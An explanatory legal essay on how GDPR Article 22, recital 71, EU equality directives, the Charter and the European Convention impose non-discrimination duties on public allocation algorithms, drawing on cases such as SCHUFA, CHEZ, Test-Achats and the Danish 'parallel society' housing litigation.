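# Non-discrimination duties for automated decisions under GDPR Article 22 and what they require of allocation algorithms

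## What Article 22 says and what an allocation algorithm does

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on the use of personal information. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied to companies and most public bodies since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are made by computer without meaningful human involvement.

An allocation algorithm is a computer procedure that public bodies use to choose who receives a scarce public resource, such as social housing, benefits, job support, a school place or hospital treatment, or whom to check for fraud. It may make the decision, recommend one or rank the people concerned.

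EU law also forbids discrimination, which roughly means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, or disadvantaging them through a neutral-looking rule that has no good justification. The word "discrimination" does not appear in Article 22, although some writers on algorithms place the prohibition there. It therefore takes some care to work out which provision imposes which duty.

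### Four designs of allocation algorithm

The simplest design ranks applicants by a score that a model predicts, and the public body works down the list until the money or places run out. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model was trained on survey data to recognise poverty in mobile phone records, and the poorest people were given priority for cash transfers.

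Other systems sort people into a few categories, and the category determines what happens next. Hospital triage, for example, uses symptoms and measurements to assign each emergency patient an urgency class, which sets how soon a doctor sees her.

A matching system assigns everybody at once. It estimates how each person would fare with each available place, then searches for the assignment with the best total outcome. One project that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed predicted how homeless people would do after receiving different types of housing, then used optimisation to get more of them out of homelessness than a first-come, first-served queue would.

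An invented example shows how this differs from ranking. Suppose a city has one supported flat and one rent subsidy. Anna has a 90 per cent chance of staying housed with the flat and 70 per cent with the subsidy. Ben's chances are 80 and 30 per cent. If the city ranks them by their chances in the flat, Anna gets it and Ben gets the subsidy, so the expected number of people still housed is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. An optimiser that maximises this number gives Ben the flat and Anna the subsidy, for 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Anna misses out on the flat because of Ben's figures, and would have got it if he had not applied. Article 22 deals with decisions about one person at a time, which fits an individual refusal better than an optimiser that decides both cases together.

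Allocation algorithms also select people for checks, as when a tax authority scores returns and sends the riskiest-looking ones to an inspector. Technically this is often a ranking, but here being picked is a disadvantage. The authority also learns the truth mainly about the people it picks, so errors about everyone else are hard to see.

In all of these designs, someone has to choose the algorithm's goal. A liver programme might favour the patients most likely to survive after a transplant, or those in the worst condition without one. Both goals are reasonable, but they can lead the programme to select different people from the same data. Esnaashari's team found that research on healthcare and disasters mostly prioritised the most vulnerable, while research on organ transplants mostly prioritised expected outcome.

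### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 4 of the GDPR, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data. For a housing list, that would usually be the city or the housing agency. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, for instance to predict work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. An employment office is profiling when its software predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work. A computer that draws lots for school places also processes personal data, but this isn't profiling because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

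Article 22(1) gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "including" suggests that an automated decision can fall under the article without any profiling, which matters for the lottery. Courts have had to consider how much human involvement takes a decision outside paragraph 1 and which effects are significant enough.

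Under paragraph 2, the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The natural exception for a public body is authorisation by law, but the authorising law must itself lay down suitable measures to safeguard the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests".

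Paragraph 3 requires the controller to put safeguards in place when a decision rests on a contract or on consent. These must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not extend this minimum list to decisions authorised by law.

Paragraph 4 concerns the special categories of data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Automated decisions may not be based on these data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. Paragraph 4 is the part of Article 22 closest to equality law, but the Article 9 list omits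 sex and age, which equality law also protects. Whether paragraph 4 covers data that merely correlate with a sensitive characteristic, as a postcode can with ethnic origin, is open to interpretation.

### Recital 71 and the force of a recital

EU laws open with numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that explain the reasons for the rules that follow. The first part of Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, mostly restates the article, with some additions. It lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the uses that a law may authorise, and a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. It ends by stating that such a measure "should not concern a child", which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to automate the allocation of school places.

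Under the second part, the controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling, correct whatever makes the data inaccurate, and keep the risk of errors low. It should also secure personal data in a way that prevents, among other things, discriminatory effects on people. The listed grounds are ethnic or racial origin, religion or belief, political opinion, sexual orientation, trade union membership, and health or genetic status.

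The call to prevent discrimination is oddly attached to the verb "secure", as if discrimination were a data security problem. The list again leaves out sex and age. However, the wording covers effects, and an algorithm's effects can follow ethnic lines even if it never receives data on anyone's ethnic origin.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, describe the recitals as explaining the rationale of the GDPR without being law themselves. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held more generally that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the actual provisions. A rejected applicant therefore cannot sue for breach of recital 71 alone.

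A recital can still settle what a vague provision means. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, an overview first published in 2019, that the Court of Justice sometimes refers to recitals in data protection cases, citing *Google Spain*. The phrase "suitable measures" in Article 22 is very vague, and the Court has used recital 71 to interpret it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, it held that the measures in a law authorising automated decisions must include a duty on the controller to prevent discriminatory effects. This gives the recital's words much more weight than their place in the preamble suggests, but only for decisions that fall under Article 22.

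### From the French law of 1978 to the present text

The rule in Article 22 grew out of a concern about computers judging people's character. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their only basis.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive spread a version of this across the EU. Member states had to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The Directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR kept that structure and added an exception for explicit consent and a paragraph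 on special category data. Hoofnagle and colleagues call the GDPR an extension and refinement of the Directive, and that description fits Article 22. The change from a directive to a regulation also mattered because, as Goodman and Flaxman explain, a directive takes effect through national legislation, whereas a regulation applies directly throughout the EU.

The wording may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the amendment to Article 22 is meant to clarify that controllers may take solely automated decisions when specific conditions hold, and that they may automate a decision they need for a contract even where a human could have taken it. The Council, which represents the member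 states, seems to have been reluctant to make this change. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a Council draft that had apparently dropped the changes to the article's structure. In June a draft from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, but the Parliament had yet to settle its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The 2016 wording applies until the two institutions agree on an amendment.

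### Whether Article 22 creates a right to non-discrimination

Esnaashari and colleagues describe non-discrimination as a right that individuals have under Article 22 and that algorithms should meet.

The team searched an academic database for papers from 2020 to 2023 on algorithms that allocate resources in healthcare, disasters, organ transplantation, food, homelessness and welfare. Six researchers screened the 1,070 results, first by title and abstract, which left 176 papers that applied an algorithm to an allocation problem, and then by full text, which left 75. Among papers that gave figures, the reported improvement averaged 49 per cent for waiting times and 20 per cent for survival rates. Only 32 per cent of the 75 papers included any ethical reasoning for the algorithm's goal, and three (4 per cent) included a check for bias.

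That is a poor result, but the sample was limited. Healthcare accounted for 71 per cent of the papers, many of them on scheduling patients and operating rooms, while homelessness and welfare accounted for the fewest. The search terms did not cover schools, employment services or fraud detection. The team also excluded tools that make predictions about people but don't directly allocate anything, which probably removed many risk-scoring systems. Publication also doesn't show that an algorithm is in use. The figure is therefore decent evidence that researchers who design allocation algorithms seldom test them for bias, but weak evidence about what European authorities do.

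Article 22 does not support the review's legal statement. None of its four paragraphs mentions discrimination, and the minimum safeguards in paragraph 3 are about human intervention and contesting the decision. The review also places a "right to explanation" in Article 22, but that wording, like the wording on discrimination, comes from recital 71. Both errors probably come from the paper by Goodman and Flaxman, which the review cites and which has a heading for each right.

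Goodman and Flaxman themselves are more careful. They trace the right to non-discrimination to Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and Articles 18 to 25 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Within the GDPR they point to recital 71 and Article 22(4), and they take both to be about profiling that uses sensitive data. This is right for Article 22(4) but too narrow for the recital, which concerns discriminatory effects regardless of the data used. They also write that the recital "explicitly requires" controllers to act, which is strong wording for a text that is not law and only uses "should".

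Article 22 can defensibly be read to impose a duty not to discriminate, because it calls for measures that safeguard a person's "rights and freedoms". Freedom from discrimination is a Charter right, so those measures ought to guard against discrimination, and *SCHUFA* confirms this where a law authorises the automated decision. But this duty exists only where Article 22 applies. If a housing officer weighs each case herself and treats the computer's ranking as one input, Article 22 may not apply at all, though the Charter and equality legislation still do.

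### Other GDPR provisions that carry part of the duty

Several GDPR duties apply whether or not a human takes part in the decision. Article 5 requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to keep them accurate. The GDPR does not define fairness, so it is arguable that a discriminatory allocation is unfair processing. The accuracy duty applies more directly. If a benefits register has more errors about recent migrants than about other residents, a model that relies on it will misjudge the migrants more often. Under Article 5(2) the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, which a public body will find hard if it has never compared its results between groups.

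Article 25 requires data protection by design. The controller must adopt measures proportionate to the risks to people's rights and freedoms that put the Article 5 principles into effect, both when it decides how the system will work and while the system is running. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing starts if the processing is likely to create a high risk to those rights and freedoms. Neither article mentions discrimination, but Recital 75 lists it among the harms that make up such a risk.

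The impact assessment is compulsory for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is "based on automated processing" and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this rule does not require the decisions to be based "solely" on automated processing. A city that ranks housing applicants by computer and leaves the final choice to its officers may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still have to carry out an assessment, which must cover the risk of discrimination. If the city finds a high risk that it cannot reduce by reasonable means, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the system.

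## What counts as discrimination in EU law

Computer scientists who write about fair algorithms often take their definition of discrimination from Andrew Altman's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Goodman and Flaxman use a short form of it, which defines discrimination as the unfair treatment of an individual because of membership in a particular group, such as a race or gender. Altman's entry is more careful and discusses whether indirect discrimination counts as discrimination at all. The short form is more widely used, but it is a poor design requirement because an allocation algorithm can satisfy it and still break EU law.

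Article 2 of the Race Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Directive 2000/78, on equality at work, repeats both definitions for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Concept of discrimination*, 2000).

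### Altman's definition against the legal ones

Direct discrimination does not have to be unfair. A public body that treats someone less favourably on grounds of ethnic origin has discriminated, even if its reasons are sensible. The Race Equality Directive allows exceptions only for genuine job requirements and for measures that prevent or compensate for existing disadvantage. A housing agency that marks down Roma applicants because its records show more rent arrears among Roma tenants therefore has no defence, even if the records are accurate. The rules are less strict for some other grounds. Directive 2000/78 lets member states justify certain direct distinctions by age, and Directive 2004/113, on sex equality in goods and services, allows a women's refuge to turn men away.

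Fairness enters EU discrimination law mainly through indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule burdens one ethnic group more than others. Such a rule is still lawful if the public body can justify it objectively. To decide that, a court must consider the rule's purpose, whether the rule achieves it and whether a milder rule would achieve it too. Anyone judging whether the rule was fair would consider roughly the same things.

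"Because of" in Altman's definition corresponds to "on grounds of" in the definition of direct discrimination. Both require a link between the treatment and the group, but the law does not require hostility. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a British case from the 1980s. An employee of St George's Hospital Medical School wrote a program to sift applications. To remove inconsistencies, he tuned it to reproduce the choices of earlier human selectors, so it gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. The case predates the directive, but such a program would also be direct discrimination under Article 2, whatever its author intended.

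Indirect discrimination is defined by its effects, not by whether someone was treated worse because of a protected characteristic. It therefore doesn't matter why the public body chose the criterion or whether anyone noticed whom it would hurt. Establishing indirect discrimination involves comparing groups, often with statistics, whereas direct discrimination involves comparing one person with another, who may be hypothetical. The directive also covers a rule that "would put" people at a disadvantage, so a criterion can be discriminatory before it has harmed anybody. A city that finds such an effect in a trial run should therefore address it before any applicant is rejected.

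The remaining element is "membership in a group", which the law also treats more broadly than the philosophical definition does. A case about electricity meters established this.

### The test in order, with *CHEZ* as the example

The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ usually installed its meters 1.70 metres above the ground. In Gizdova mahala, a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, it put them six to seven metres up. A grocer in the district complained that she could not reach hers. She was not Roma, according to University College Cork's case summary, *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia*. The company replied that people in the district had tampered with meters and connected to the network illegally.

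In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015), usually called *CHEZ*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the grocer could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours from a measure that might be directed at them. An ethnic Dane in a mostly immigrant housing estate, or a white applicant with a "bad" postcode, can bring a claim on the same basis.

A court must first find a ground that the relevant law protects. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice described ethnic origin as the idea of social groups marked by features such as common nationality, faith, language, culture and background. In later cases, it added that none of these features is enough alone. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, object that people often discriminate by a single feature, such as a surname or a nationality. They see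 a loophole that lets governments exclude people by one formally unprotected criterion. The objection also applies to algorithms, because a model that uses country of birth does not, by that fact alone, use ethnic origin in the Court's sense.

To establish direct discrimination, a court compares the complainant with someone in a similar position. This was easy in *CHEZ*, since all the company's household customers needed to read their meters. It was harder to establish why the company had raised the meters in a Roma district. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider that the company had blamed meter tampering mainly on Roma, and that it had raised every meter in the district, including those of customers who had never tampered with one. If ethnic origin was behind the decision to introduce or keep the practice, it was direct discrimination and no further analysis was needed. A court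 would ask the same question about a benefits office that sent inspectors to every claimant in a Roma district.

If the reason for the treatment was not ethnic, the court looks at indirect discrimination, which requires a "particular disadvantage". The disadvantage has to fall on one group more than on others, but it need not be serious or obvious. This matters for allocation algorithms, where the harm may be a lower place on a waiting list or a somewhat higher chance of an inspection.

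*Legitimate aim.* The Court accepted that preventing fraud and keeping the network safe were legitimate aims. Most public allocation systems pass this step, since helping the neediest and catching fraud are plainly public purposes. Saving money is a weaker reason. Italy required ten years' residence for its "citizens' income", a benefit for poor households, and defended the rule partly by citing the administrative and economic burden of paying more people. The Court rejected this defence and found indirect discrimination against refugees, according to Agence Europe's *Italian rules on granting citizens' income discriminate against refugees*. The case rested on refugees' right to equal treatment in social assistance rather than the Race Equality Directive, but the reasoning on justification is much the same.

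To be an appropriate means, a measure must actually and consistently serve its aim. A fraud model that finds no more fraud than random selection would fail this test, so a public body that has never compared its model with random selection will struggle to justify it.

A measure fails the necessity test if a less harmful one would achieve the aim equally well. In *CHEZ*, there was evidence that other electricity companies had dealt with tampering without raising the meters. Even if no alternative would work, the harm must not be out of proportion to the aim, and the Court counted the insult of treating a whole district as suspects as part of that harm. The test applies fairly directly to algorithms. If a slightly less accurate version would put a group at much less of a disadvantage, the public body needs a strong reason to keep the more accurate one.

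### Accurate statistics as a defence: *Test-Achats*

Designers of predictive systems tend to assume, as insurers did, that a variable is acceptable if it predicts the outcome. Directive 2004/113 barred insurers from charging women and men different premiums, but its Article 5(2) let member states permit differences where relevant and accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law that used this exception.

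In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012. Since then, insurers have had to offer unisex premiums in new contracts, however good their data. The Court reasoned that the EU legislature had set a goal of equal premiums and treated women and men as comparable for that purpose, then defeated the goal by allowing an exception with no end date. The Court did not deny that group averages can help predict risk, so those who read the ruling as a general ban on statistical reasoning about groups overstate it.

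Still, the result makes it harder to justify including sex in an allocation model on the ground that it improves predictions. A young man who drives more carefully than most young women would still pay a premium based on the average young man's risk. Accuracy at the group level does not answer his complaint, and it did not save the exception in *Test-Achats*.

### The Danish public housing case

Danish public housing law contains what amounts to a very simple allocation algorithm, whose inputs De Vries and Ganty describe. An area is a "parallel society" if it meets at least two of four criteria on unemployment, education, crime and income, and if at least half of its residents are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries". After five years as a parallel society, it becomes a "transformation area", formerly a "hard ghetto". The landlord then has to reduce the share of public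 family housing, which can mean selling or demolishing buildings and ending tenants' leases. If an area meets the same socioeconomic criteria but fewer than half of its residents belong to this group, it is classed as "vulnerable" and its residents keep their homes. For this purpose, "Western" countries are the EU states, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, the European microstates, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

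Tenants from Slagelse and Copenhagen sued, and the High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) how to apply the Race Equality Directive. The CJEU answered on 18 December 2025. According to its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a criterion can be linked to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic origins at once. A higher risk of losing one's lease is itself less favourable treatment, and offensive labels in a law may be as well.

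FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, reproduces the Court's formal answer. The law is directly discriminatory if its adoption was based on the ethnic origin of the majority in the areas concerned and all their inhabitants are worse off than those of comparable areas below the 50 per cent threshold. If the law is instead neutral in form, it is indirectly discriminatory when it puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage and is disproportionate. On proportionality, the Court stressed that eviction is one of the most severe intrusions on a person's home life, and that Article 7 of the Charter requires a national court to weigh this. It also doubted whether a law that spares equally poor areas pursues social cohesion consistently.

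De Vries and Ganty thought this left the Danish courts hardly any room to deny direct discrimination. They also thought the second branch would cause confusion, because if "non-Western" is not an ethnic criterion, it is unclear which ethnic group the law is supposed to disadvantage.

Denmark's Supreme Court took that approach on 23 November 2026. The case concerned Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør where a housing association had ended 91 leases to keep the area off the "hard ghetto" list. The court found that the criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. So even a deliberate plan to bring the non-Western share down to 50 per cent would not have been direct discrimination. The claim of indirect discrimination also failed, because nothing in the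 case gave grounds for finding that the terminations had an indirectly discriminatory effect, according to the court's summary quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026). The court's own notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), gives the same result on both claims.

This is hard to reconcile with the EU judgment. The Court of Justice had described the Danish criterion as a complex combination of birthplace, parents' origins and nationality, the kind it requires for ethnic origin. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told Reuters that the EU ruling gave the Danish courts some leeway and that they were making full use of it. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, complained that the judges had looked more at the law's wording than at its application.

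The Supreme Court's ruling does not decide the Slagelse and Copenhagen cases, and no judgment in them appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds every national court that faces a similar issue. A designer in another member state would therefore be unwise to rely on the Danish result to treat "non-Western background" as a neutral variable.

### Which grounds are protected for which resource

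Each equality directive has its own lists of grounds and fields, so the same algorithm may be unlawful when it allocates one resource and fall outside the directives when it allocates another.

| Resource | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job services (guidance, training, access to work) | Covered (2000/43) | Covered (2006/54) | Covered (2000/78) |
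| Social security | Covered (2000/43) | Partly covered (79/7) | Not covered |
| Housing | Covered (2000/43) | Covered as a service to the public (2004/113) | Not covered |
| Health care | Covered (2000/43) | Covered as a service to the public (2004/113) | Not covered |
| Education | Covered (2000/43) | Vocational training only (2006/54) | Vocational training only (2000/78) |

The largest gap is in the last column. An employment office may not use a jobseeker's age to deny her training without justification, but no equality directive stops a housing agency from using her age to deny her a flat. Directive 2000/78 also expressly excludes payments from state social security schemes. The Commission proposed in 2008 to extend the four grounds to social protection, health care, education and housing. The proposal needs a unanimous vote in the Council, which has never adopted it.

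EU sex equality law has smaller gaps in coverage. Directive 79/7 covers statutory benefits for sickness, invalidity, old age, work accidents and unemployment, but not family benefits. In *Smithson* (1992), the Court held that the directive did not cover a British housing benefit either. Directive 2004/113 excludes education, so an algorithm that disadvantaged girls when allocating school places would not breach any equality directive unless the places were for vocational training.

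Ethnic origin has the widest protection, but the Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. EU citizens and refugees have rights to equal treatment under other EU rules, as the Italian case illustrates. Fraud checks are not a separate field in any of the directives. Checks on benefit claimants presumably belong to the same field as the benefit itself, so ethnic profiling of claimants would fall under "social protection". Selection for a tax audit is harder to assign to a field.

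The EU equality directives set minimum standards. Many member states protect more grounds in more fields, so a lawyer would check national equality law before concluding that there is a gap in protection.

### When the Charter and the European Convention fill the gaps

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion, political opinion, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The list is open and isn't tied to particular resources. Article 20 provides that everyone is equal before the law. The Court reads this as barring public authorities from treating comparable situations differently without an objective justification, and a claimant under Article 20 doesn't need to rely on a listed ground.

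The Charter would close every gap in the table if it always applied, but Article 51 limits it to the EU's own institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. In *Test-Achats*, the Court could use the Charter to strike down part of a directive because the case concerned the EU's own legislation. The Danish case fell under the Charter because the Race Equality Directive applied. By contrast, in *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish municipality had dismissed a childminder, allegedly because he was obese. The Court held that EU law has no general ban on obesity discrimination, that the list of protected grounds in Directive 2000/78 could not be extended to include obesity, and that the Charter did not apply to the case. He could succeed only if his condition amounted to a disability.

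The GDPR can connect allocation algorithms to EU law where nothing else does. A member state that authorises automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b) is using a conditional exception in EU law, which the Court generally treats as implementing EU law. The authorising law would then have to respect Articles 20 and 21 of the Charter, even for grounds that no directive protects in housing, such as age. The Charter clearly governs the safeguards in that law, but it is arguable whether it also governs the city's underlying policy, for example a preference for young families that would be the same if the city used paper forms. Even where Article 22 does not apply, courts must interpret the GDPR's other rules in line with the Charter.

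The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU member states whether or not EU law is involved. Article 14 also has an open list of protected grounds, ending in "other status", but it only protects people in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets this limit generously. The facts need only fall within the general area of another right, and nobody has to prove that the right was breached. Social security benefits usually come under the protection of property, school places under the right to education, and housing under respect for the home.

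*Bah v United Kingdom* (2011) shows how this applies to a scarce resource. A woman from Sierra Leone with permanent leave to stay in Britain became homeless with her son. The council did not give her priority for housing because her son's right to stay was conditional, and the law disregarded such children. The Strasbourg court said that the Convention does not give anyone a right to housing from the state, but a state that provides housing must do so without discrimination. It accepted immigration status as an "other status", but she lost because the court found such criteria reasonable when there is not enough housing for everyone.

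That result is fairly typical. Under Article 14 of the Convention, any difference in treatment can in principle be justified, but some grounds require stronger reasons than others. Differences based on sex need very weighty reasons, and a difference based decisively on ethnic origin can almost never be justified. States have much more latitude on immigration status and on social and economic policy generally. The Convention therefore covers the gaps in the table, but with weaker protection than the directives give. If an algorithm passes over a disabled person for social housing, that person can at least make a national court examine the reasons.

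### Groups that an algorithm creates

Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their house number included a letter, such as 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use this example, among others, to introduce a problem that neither Altman's definition nor the directives were designed to address. Machine learning sorts people by whatever predicts the outcome, and the resulting groups may have no name and no connection with ethnicity or sex. In public services, a model might predict that jobseekers who submit their forms at night from an old phone are unlikely to find work, and the office might then spend less on helping them.

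One reason to protect algorithmic groups is that the harm to them can be just as real. People in flats numbered 4A may be poorer than people in detached houses, and higher charges make them poorer still, but none of the directives lists poverty as a protected ground. A second reason is that a company that wants to exclude people with dark skin can try to evade the law by looking for a combination of car model, postcode and birth year that picks out nearly the same people. Existing law covers such proxies in principle, but someone first has to discover the correlation. Sandra Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) adds that the law protects traits such as ethnic origin partly because people cannot change them, and that people also cannot change their place in an algorithmic group if they don't know the group exists.

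The case against protecting every group an algorithm creates starts from the fact that all allocation rules create groups. Goodman and Flaxman remark that allocation by profiling is in a certain sense inherently discriminatory, since it decides about people by the category they fall into. If each category counted as a protected group, courts would have to review every threshold in every system, and designers could never finish testing. With a closed list of protected groups, designers know what to test for. The list also marks out groups with a history of exclusion, such as Roma and disabled people, and would lose some of that meaning if it included people grouped together because they fill in forms at night. Bad predictions about those people are a real problem, but arguably one of accuracy, which Article 5 of the GDPR already covers.

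Both sides are partly arguing about private companies, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius take their examples from the private sector, where a shop may, within limits, set its prices as it likes. A public body has less freedom because it must be able to give reasons for treating citizens differently. Article 20 of the Charter requires this wherever EU law applies and is not limited to listed grounds. Article 14 of the Convention may also help. In *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court accepted country of residence as an "other status", so a postcode might qualify. But the court also said the status must be an identifiable characteristic, and a cluster of two hundred variables that disappears when the model is retrained probably isn't one.

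An open list of protected grounds with light review seems better for public allocation. The office would have the modest burden of showing that the night-time forms predict something relevant and that its response is reasonable, while the strict tests would remain for ethnic origin, sex and the other established grounds. The objection about endless litigation is weaker here than it first appears, because the Strasbourg court has applied an open list for decades and rejects most weak claims at the justification stage. However, an open list would not ensure that the jobseeker knows the model has put her in a group.

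## When an allocation is a solely automated decision

If the office's decision falls under Article 22, the jobseeker has a better chance of finding out, because Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR then oblige the office to disclose that it decides by computer and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty to prevent discriminatory effects, which the Court of Justice derived from recital 71, also applies only to decisions under Article 22. Both duties therefore depend on the three conditions in Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

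### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision". The term covers a letter refusing someone a flat, but also any "measure" with the same effects (recital 71). A decision must concern a particular person, so a forecast of how many hospital beds a city will need next winter does not count, even though it may affect thousands of patients.

Whether processing is solely automated depends on what part people play in the decision, not on how sophisticated the software is. A program that refuses housing benefit to everyone above an income limit is as automated as a neural network. A computerised lottery for school places probably counts too, although it involves no profiling. Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", but a recital cannot narrow Article 22.

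Legal effects are changes to a person's rights or legal status. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 as the Article 29 Working Party, give the denial of child benefit or housing benefit as an example. The authorities consider an effect "similarly significant" if it seriously changes someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or at the extreme leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples include decisions that affect access to health services or education. Most public allocation meets this condition. Nobody has a right to one particular council flat, but a low score that keeps a family in a hostel for two more years affects them about as much as losing a benefit would.

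Article 22 covers decisions with favourable effects as well as harmful ones. The EU directive on police data, adopted together with the GDPR, restricts automated decisions with an "adverse" legal effect, but Article 22 doesn't include that word. So if a benefits office lets software approve the easy claims and passes the rest to staff, the software's approvals are still automated decisions under Article 22.

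### When a human takes part

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. If staff routinely apply a profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in May 2018, has endorsed them.

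Whether a housing officer's review meets these requirements depends on ordinary working conditions. An officer who needs her manager's permission to depart from the ranking, but not to follow it, has little authority. An officer who sees only the score cannot consider all the data. An officer who has to clear 120 files in a six-hour shift has only three minutes for each.

Courts have examined what human reviewers actually do, even when a company's formal process includes them. Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before the company deactivated drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the court found that this involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, and applied Article 22.

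An automated decision is still solely automated if people act only before or after it. Officials write the eligibility rules and clerks type in the applications, but neither decides the case. An appeal to a human doesn't change this either, because Article 22(3) treats human intervention as a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision. If the possibility of an appeal took a decision outside the article, that safeguard would never apply.

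### *SCHUFA*: when the score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that the decision can come before somebody accepts or rejects the applicant at the end of the procedure.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden,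 which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, given how lenders used it. It found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The automation was not in dispute, because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling by computer. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, so that it plays a determining role, producing the score significantly affects the applicant.

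Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), points out that the Court seems to have reversed two of the conditions. When it discussed effects, it considered whether the score determines the outcome of the application, which looks more like a test of whether the score is a decision. As a result, the Court never examined what the bank's employees did with OQ's file. A score can therefore be a solely automated decision even if a person signs the refusal that follows.

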